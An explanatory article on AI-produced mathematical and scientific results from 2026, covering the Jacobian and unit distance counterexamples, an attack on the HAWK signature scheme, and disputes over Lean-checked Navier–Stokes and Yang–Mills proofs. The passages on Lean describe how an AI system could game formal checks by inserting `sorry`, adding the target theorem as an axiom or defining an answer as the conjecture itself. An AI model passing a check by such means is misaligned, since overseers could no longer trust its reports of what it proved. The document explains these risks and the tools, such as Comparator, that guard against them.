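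Laboratory tests are slow, and a failed test is weak evidence that a material can't be made, because another recipe might work. The A-Lab tried 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, one such lab would need more than 300 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals once. GNoME's list is close to the kind of unmanageable output that Carter worried about.

After a successful synthesis, chemists still have to identify what they have made. They sometimes cannot use X-rays to distinguish an ordered compound from its disordered version. In two of the arc-melted samples, the difference was in how iron and cobalt atoms were arranged. These elements are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the extra peaks that would reveal the order are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak.

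Then they have to find out whether anyone has made the compound before. Di Gianluca and colleagues used the databases to screen out known compounds but missed three, and found the papers on those only in a later search. One of the three, YSnCu, was in the main database of experimental structures, yet the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

Software could speed up the check for whether a compound is new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took a few seconds to find close matches among known structures for all 43 compounds that the A-Lab had made in full or in part. Two of the compounds were already in the database with the same composition. For the rest, the program can measure each crystal's distance from the nearest known structure, but chemists have not agreed how large that distance must be for a compound to count as new.

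## Results that specialists could check and explain quickly: the Jacobian conjecture, unit distances and HAWK

In 2026, AI models disproved two famous conjectures, the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a conjecture about unit distances in geometry. Another model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Specialists quickly confirmed all three results and could soon explain them. Mathematicians can settle some questions quickly because a single counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a counterexample can be short. Chemists, by contrast, can spend weeks making a predicted crystal and still disagree about what they have made.

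### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers, adds and multiplies them in fixed ways, and returns a list of the same length. If each list is treated as a point in space, the map moves every point to a new position. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes the space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally invertible, so two different points close enough together never land on the same spot. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map sends every point back to where it started.

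Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general one in 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Mathematicians including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on the social network X. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the map sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these three coordinates:

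- *u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)*
- *y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*
- *2x − 3x²y − x³z*

Anyone can check by hand that two points collide. At (0, 0, −1/4), *u* is 1 and every term vanishes except *u³z*, so the point goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so *u* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The three coordinates are then:

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
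- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

This point and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also go to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, so the original map has no inverse.

The remaining step is to check that the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere. Near the origin, the three coordinates behave like *z*, *y* and 2*x*, which gives a determinant of −2. Showing that it is −2 at every other point takes more algebra, but the calculation is routine.

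Formal checks followed within about a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July. They note that checks in Lean appeared the same day. They proved that the determinant is −2 everywhere, that the map sends the three points to the same point, and that it has no polynomial inverse. They also added coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, which gives a counterexample in every dimension above three. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

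### Digesting the counterexample

These checks confirmed that the formula was correct, but mathematicians still had no idea why it worked. They call the next stage digestion, which means reworking such a result until specialists understand why it is true. Terence Tao published an explanation of this kind, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), two days after Alpöge's post.

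Tao began by estimating how unlikely the map looks. If all three coordinates are polynomials of degree seven, the determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All of them except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip). The three coordinates have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

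The explanation starts from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one:

*(as + bt)(cs² + dst + et²)*.

The result is a cubic polynomial in *s* and *t*. This multiplication defines a map from the five coefficients (*a* to *e*) to the four coefficients of the cubic. Undoing it means recovering the two factors from their product. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so the map is three-to-one.

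There is also a less interesting ambiguity, because doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it by fixing a quantity called the resultant:

*a²e − abd + b²c = 1*.

The resultant is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root. Setting it to 1 fixes the scale and keeps the linear polynomial's root distinct from the quadratic's roots. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which belongs to the linear polynomial. The map is therefore locally invertible, although three different pairs of factors can give the same cubic.

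This is nearly a counterexample, but the conjecture concerns maps from ordinary space. The pairs of polynomials with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional space that no polynomial change of coordinates can turn into an ordinary one. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has 1 as its coefficient of *s²t*:

*ad + bc = 1*.

The slice turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. If *a* is not zero, one can choose *a*, *b* and *c* freely and solve the two equations for *d* and *e*. The solutions involve division by *a*, so the case *a* = 0 needs separate treatment. There the equations reduce to *b²c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, which force *b* and *c* to be 1 and leave *d* and *e* free. Every value of *a* thus leaves two numbers free, and the remaining task is to find coordinates that cover all the cases together. In the notation of Alpöge's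 map, Tao's choice is

*a = x, b = 1 + xy, c = 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z*.

With this choice, *d* and *e* become polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*, and Tao also gives polynomials for converting back. The three coordinates of Alpöge's map are the cubic's *t³* coefficient, twice its *st²* coefficient and twice its *s³* coefficient.

The three colliding points now make sense. All of them stand for the cubic *t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)*, with a different factor split off each time:

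| Point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | *(s − t/2)(s + t/2)* |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s − t/2* | *t(s + t/2)* |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | *−(s + t/2)* | *−t(s − t/2)* |

Tao could not fully explain why this slice works. Each possible slice corresponds to its own cubic expression, and only slices whose cubic has exactly two equal roots give ordinary space. Tao could verify this with coordinates but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) supplied an explanation without coordinates, derived from a general theorem that picks out the same slices. The paper traces the geometric picture behind the map to a comment Andy Jiang made one day after Alpöge's post. Jiang had found that picture using AI, so AI contributed to the explanation as well as to the counterexample.

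Other mathematicians found their own ways to derive the counterexample, or part of it. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reaches essentially the same map by hand, starting from attempts to extend the polynomial *x + x²y*. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong use a few simple conditions to derive which terms can appear in the formulas, but their approach does not give the coefficients.

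Mathematicians also built on the result within weeks. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) starts from David Speyer's observation that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve, and constructs new counterexamples in which as many different points as one likes are mapped to the same typical point. Mathematicians had already shown that several other conjectures are equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture, so those are false too. In *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, de Bondt (2026) worked out explicit counterexamples to one of them.

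### The unit distance conjecture

The geometric conjecture dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight such pairs when arranged in a line and 12 in a three-by-three grid.

Erdős found that a large grid does better if the unit is longer than the spacing between neighbouring points. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². From any point of the grid, 16 different steps therefore lead to a point at distance √65, such as one step right and eight up. If one shrinks the grid until √65 becomes the unit, most points have 16 partners instead of four. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more partners, and Erdős reached

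*n^(1 + C/log log n)*

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better: for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n^(1 + δ)* once *n* is large enough. The best proven limit, from 1984, was much higher, at about *n^(4/3)*.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n^(1 + δ)* pairs one unit apart.

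The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a + bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of more complicated number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain how this produces unit distances:

1. Each number in such a system has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. Together the numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions.
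2. Some steps in this grid move every one of the *f* coordinates by exactly one unit. Number theory guarantees many of these steps.
3. Take all the grid points inside a box and keep only one coordinate of each. This gives a set of points in an ordinary plane, and any two points joined by one of the special steps end up exactly one unit apart.
4. The box contains at most *Bᶠ* points, while the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *Aᶠ*. Here *A* and *B* are fixed numbers, and *A* is larger than *B*.

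The number of pairs is then at least roughly the number of points raised to the power log *A* / log *B*. This exponent is above 1 and does not shrink as *f* grows, which contradicts the conjecture. The argument requires number systems with ever larger *f* whose grids do not become too sparse. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew how to construct them using Golod-Shafarevich theory.

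### What the nine mathematicians did

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI checked the proof and then asked outside mathematicians to check it too. They approached Daniel Litt because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich constructions, and he was soon convinced. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a shorter and somewhat more general proof, with individual comments. Will Sawin, for instance, noticed that the argument needs only one prime number, whereas the model had used many. The new proof takes a few pages and assumes a graduate course in algebraic number theory.

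Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks checking went smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to go through the details of a longer one. Not everyone named on the paper checked the whole argument. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail, and he comments on AI's abilities instead.

According to Scientific American, outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output. They could still check the proof, but this limits what they can say about how the model found it.

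Sawin explains that people missed the idea because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid, choosing another number system and letting the grid grow, only gives Erdős's bound again. This happens with any number system, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of systems would do better. Most experts also believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same nine people would have found one if someone had asked them to spend as much time searching as they spent on the model's proof.

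Wood also criticises the model's paper for leaving out earlier work with closely related ideas. The nine added references to that work in their version, so readers can see where the ideas came from.

Thomas Bloom asks whether the proof taught people anything about discrete geometry, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has more to offer the subject than geometers had suspected, but it did not bring new geometric tools, which a proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed. The nine understand the construction well enough to see where it stops working. Sawin tried to extend it to unit distances in three dimensions and to a related problem about the number of different distances, and found serious obstacles to both.

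### What people built on the unit distance proof

The model's proof did not specify δ, and the simplified proof gives a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) soon improved the bound in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* by constructing better number systems, and OpenAI gives the resulting δ as 0.014.

Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues then used number systems of the same general kind against another conjecture of Erdős's, about sums and products. Adding any two of the numbers from 1 to 10 (or one to itself) gives only 19 different results, but multiplying them gives 42. For the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, there are only 19 different products but 55 sums. According to the sum-product conjecture, for any set of *n* numbers, at least one of these counts must grow almost as fast as *n²*. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) disproves this, and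 credits the unit distance result with inspiring another attempt. The new construction needed much less number theory. By June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) had extended the approach to related problems.

AI systems have done some of the same work. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports proofs by an AI agent. The human author verified them, using models from the same family to help understand them. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the unit distance problem to a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction. The researchers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem, but the draft suggests that more than one model could find the idea.

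### HAWK and the hidden symmetry

A digital signature lets people check who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Web browsers use these signatures to confirm that they have reached the right site. The method is safe only if nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

Large quantum computers could break most of the signature methods now in use, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a contest for new ones. One entry was HAWK, from an international team that included the cryptographer Leo Ducas. Its secret key is essentially a table of numbers, or matrix, *B*, and its public key is *Q = BᵀB*, where *Bᵀ* is *B* with its rows and columns swapped. Here is a toy example with ordinary whole numbers:

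```
B = | 2  1 |      Q = | 5  3 |
    | 1  1 |          | 3  2 |
```

Anyone who finds a suitable matrix that multiplies out to *Q* in this way can forge signatures. Trial and error is enough for a matrix this small, but in HAWK-512, one of the versions proposed for use, the problem has 1,024 dimensions. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, Claude's explanation for general readers, compares the public key to a scrambled description of a grid and the secret key to a tidy description of the same grid.

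In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the grid could recover the key far more easily. They did not know how to find such a symmetry from the public key. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a way to do this.

The entries of HAWK's matrices are built from powers of a number ζ. Replacing ζ by −ζ reverses the sign of every odd power and turns *B* into a new matrix, τ(*B*). The symmetry comes from

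*V = B⁻¹τ(B)*.

*V* depends on the secret key, but Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a smaller grid, and *V* is one of its shortest vectors. An attacker searches for those vectors, identifies *V* with a simple test, and applies van Gent and Pulles' method to get a working key.

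The hardest part of such an attack is finding short vectors, and its cost grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces the dimension of this search from 513 to 257. The Anthropic researchers estimate the effect as follows:

| Version | Operations before | Operations after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

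Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes this as halving HAWK's key strength. The dimension of the search does halve, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28 to 41%. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are still impractical to break.

The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Several copies worked together, and one found how to make the key idea work, though another had rejected it as infeasible. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on these grids, and mostly gave advice on project management.

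### How the designers checked the attack and withdrew HAWK

The attack was easy to test because Anthropic published a program that carries it out. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server to recover a HAWK-256 key. The program then signs a message with that key and checks the signature using NIST's reference software. A valid signature shows that the key works, even to someone who doesn't understand the mathematics. The test covers only HAWK-256, the practice version, so the claims about the larger versions rest on the proof and on estimates of the computation required.

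Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments, followed the discussion on NIST's public forum, where a cryptographer reported independently confirming the result within about five hours of the announcement. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, but they had already had weeks to study the attack privately, so the checking took longer than those 17 hours.

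HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest step. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive. According to slides in PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), NIST required any new entry based on grids like HAWK's to do significantly better than two methods it had already chosen, or to offer substantial extra security.

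NIST's contest is designed to find such weaknesses before anyone depends on a method. Between rounds, outsiders try to break the entries. NIST accepted 40 entries for the first round and 14 for the second. Its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), published in May, listed HAWK among the remaining nine, so its loss left eight. Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025), written on behalf of NIST, encouraged further attacks and searches for errors. NIST had also named HAWK's relatively new security assumptions as its main challenge, according to a participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). HAWK's designers had published the weaker HAWK-256 for attackers to practise on. NIST did not need a new procedure to handle Claude's attack, and no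 manufacturer had to replace anything.

People had come close to the same result. Daniël van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing, and Ducas mentions three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded. Two days after the announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted another attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. It reduces the dimension of the search for HAWK-512 from 513 to 385, a smaller gain than Claude's. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) describe a much faster attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, but it depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers. Qtonic Quantum also mentions a weaker attack that another researcher produced with GPT-5.6, using a different method.

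Specialists could quickly see what the attack meant for other methods because so many of them were working on the problem. Straznickas and Weis explain which number systems would avoid the attack and why it does not affect Falcon, a related method that NIST had already selected. Designers can use this in the next scheme. Ducas wants to use the time after the withdrawal to understand the ideas properly.

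### Short checks and waiting experts

On the day it published the HAWK attack, Anthropic also announced a result that was much harder to check. The same model had found a faster attack on a form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. This attack also cost about $100,000 and took the model about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could not run the attack because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, so they tested its parts, ran a complete attack on a much smaller cipher, and calculated the rest. They also had to learn much of the field first, because they were not cryptographers.

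All three successes had a short argument or test. Alpöge's map fits in a social media post, the simplified unit distance proof takes a few pages, and the HAWK program runs in an afternoon. Each also reached experts who already knew the question, could judge an answer and wanted one. These results are not a random sample of what AI models produce, however. Wood points out that readers can learn nothing from the unit distance proof about the times a model has claimed a proof and been wrong, and warns that mathematicians are not prepared for convincing but false proofs. Having interested experts is also not enough when a proof is too long to read, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

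## When the checked theorem is not quite the one announced: Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

In September and October 2026, OpenAI announced AI proofs concerning two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, and the other concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles. Neither is as easy to read as the simplified unit distance proof. The written Navier–Stokes proof has more than 120 pages and the Yang–Mills material has 1,147, so people relied heavily on Lean's checks of both.

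People still had to establish that each formal statement was the theorem the company had announced, a task known as statement matching.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to read claims of this kind in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Buzzard recommends asking four questions, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

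1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the component that checks the proof?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Here is Buzzard's faulty Lean version, with shorter names:

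```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", `ℕ` means the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but would not accept a proof of it. Requiring *x* and *y* to be greater than zero fixes the statement.

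A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the author makes this repair but types `x < 0` instead of `x > 0`. No natural number is below zero, so the statement applies to no numbers and is true for that reason alone. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think Lean had checked Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anyone who knows Lean can find such a mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer because Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks the definitions they need. Buzzard cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, and this statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600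 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Many of these definitions describe the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the general families.

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition were wrong, the list would probably omit a group that exists, which would make the classification false and impossible to prove. But a mistake that made the list too inclusive could go unnoticed.

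Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released together in October, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code did so. In the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code's main theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claims about the proof until the code compiled, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

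Code that compiles may still fail to prove its statement. Authors can mark a gap in a proof with `sorry`, and Lean will compile the rest. They can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and an AI system could add the theorem itself as an axiom. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that guards against this. One file contains the agreed statement, and the AI system writes its proof in a second file. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator guarantees that the second file proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel.

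Comparator cannot check whether the agreed statement is the right one. Reservoir also warns about challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. A solver asked whether a conjecture is true or false might define its answer as the conjecture itself, then prove only that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check of such definitions, possibly by a person.

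The fourth question arises because Lean's kernel has had a bug of this kind. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, which can expose such bugs when their results differ.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

*∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f*, with *∇·u = 0*.

Here *u* is the velocity at each place and time, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives its causes. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

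The prize problem asks whether motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The official description offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. Statements A and B say that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that it can break down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force. (B and D are about motion that repeats periodically in space.)

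On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. The fast region shrinks quickly enough for the total energy to stay finite.

The result would be trivial if the force did not have to be smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite at noon, set the pressure to zero, and define the force *f* as whatever balances the equation. But that force normally becomes infinite at noon too. OpenAI's agents had to find a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. A Lean statement that omitted the requirement of a smooth force at the moment of breakdown would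 therefore be far too easy to prove.

Smaller details matter too. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives Lean versions of the official statements. Writing them required deciding, for instance, what a rate of change means at time zero, when there is no earlier moment to compare with. The Lean versions use a derivative taken only forward in time.

OpenAI published a summary, a paper and the Lean code. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the company's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write the Lean version and verify it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

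Statement C of the official problem explicitly allows a smooth outside force. OpenAI's theorem does not show that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, which would be a stronger result, but the problem does not require that. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* nevertheless questions whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the prize's terms, and treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt.

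### A formal proof that differs from the written one

OpenAI's paper and its Lean code both arrive at the theorem, but not always by the same steps. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and concludes that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

A simple example uses the polynomial *x³ − x² − x + 1*, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, and was asked to write the same argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors, *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*, and returned a valid proof, so the code compiled even though the user's argument was wrong.

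Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation *Nφ = F*. Here *F* is a known smooth function on a two-dimensional surface that wraps around in both directions, *N* takes the derivative in one fixed direction, and *φ* is the unknown. The lemma bounds the size of *φ* and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the size of the derivatives of *F*. The paper's version needs *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5.

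The reason is a difference in how the two proofs add up waves. One can write *F* as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by at most about *|k|ᵐ*, and undoing *N* multiplies it by at most about *|k|*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as *|k|^(−m−4)*. The contribution of each wave is then at most about

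*|k|ᵐ × |k| × |k|^(−m−4) = |k|⁻³*.

The sum of these contributions over all *k* is finite, because in two dimensions the sum of any power that falls off faster than *|k|⁻²* converges. The paper's estimate therefore appears to be right. The Lean proof uses *|k|⁻⁴* instead, so it requires an extra derivative and proves a weaker estimate.

Their other example comes from the part of the proof showing that two solutions with the same starting motion and force must have the same velocity. The theorem needs this step to rule out another solution that stays smooth. The written proof cites a known result and bounds one quantity in terms of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses a different argument that avoids the cited result, and its bound also depends on how sharply the difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to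 compare.

They attribute such differences to the way AI systems translate proofs. The model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. That proof can pass without preserving the original argument, and it has to depart from the argument if the original contains a mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not say that the written proof contains an error. The formal proof works with the weaker version of Lemma 8.6, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which a reader could take as a promise of the same theorem but not of the same proof.

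The differences matter more to mathematicians who want to use the written paper. Someone who needs Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives cannot rely on the Lean check and has to read the paper's proof. Students who learn the argument from the paper are also learning something Lean has only partly checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

Bastounis and colleagues also claim more generally that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. No program can do that. However, this limit applies to methods meant to work for all possible texts, and people may still be able to compare one paper with one set of Lean files. Bastounis and colleagues found checking by hand highly time-consuming, but when they asked GPT-6 Astra about the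 relevant passages, it described each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in just over three minutes.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians had an official statement to compare with the code. Yang–Mills was harder, because people first had to agree on what a proof must show.

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954, and it came to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists successfully use approximations and simulations of it. But *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that nobody had defined the exact theory by a set of axioms and proved that the axioms make sense. A description can sound reasonable and still describe nothing, as "the largest whole number" does. A proof of existence constructs a mathematical object and shows that it has all the required properties,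 which for a quantum theory include obeying special relativity.

Solving the prize problem requires proving first that the theory exists and then that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) notes that OpenAI answered only half of the question.

The 4gravitons blogger had not expected AI to solve this problem soon, and thought the difficulty was partly social. To an outsider, the field seemed full of competing assumptions and objections to them. One person might be convinced they had solved the problem while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory.

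Even a careful attempt to state the problem in Lean can go wrong. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* lists faults in one set of formal statements. In Yang–Mills theory, a more basic quantity determines the field strength, but this Lean version lets the two vary independently. It also calls for the symmetries of relativity but accepts any symmetry group instead. As a result, a two-dimensional toy model satisfies its existence statement, so someone could prove that statement in Lean without showing anything about the four-dimensional theory that physicists use.

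### The committee chaired by David Gross

OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills result on 26 October without publishing the proof. According to DoNews, the company announced three groups of results at once and gave each to a team of outside experts it called shepherds. The shepherds were to understand and verify the proofs, explain them readably, check which earlier work the proofs drew on, and decide how to release the material.

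David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize and made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, assembled the physics team. Its other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to the blog 4gravitons, Jaffe is a major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent, and Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. The blog also suggests that OpenAI may have approached Gross to win the approval of a leading figure in the field.

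OpenAI had announced the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only the particles that carry the force. It also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and a theory that completes the Standard Model of particle physics. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the institute where Gross works, describes pure Yang–Mills as a subproblem, and the committee started with it.

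On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the written one. Bastounis and colleagues made the second comparison for Navier–Stokes. The committee also adopted written rules and procedures, and promised a full day's notice before releasing anything.

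By then, many people were annoyed that they could not see the proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 pages would have to wait. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that the Lean code appeared on 10 November with part of the material still missing. The committee published a validation and an assessment with it.

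In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the announced theorem. The formal theorem that OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. OpenAI's system had therefore constructed a suitable object, but the theorem it presented did not establish enough about that object.

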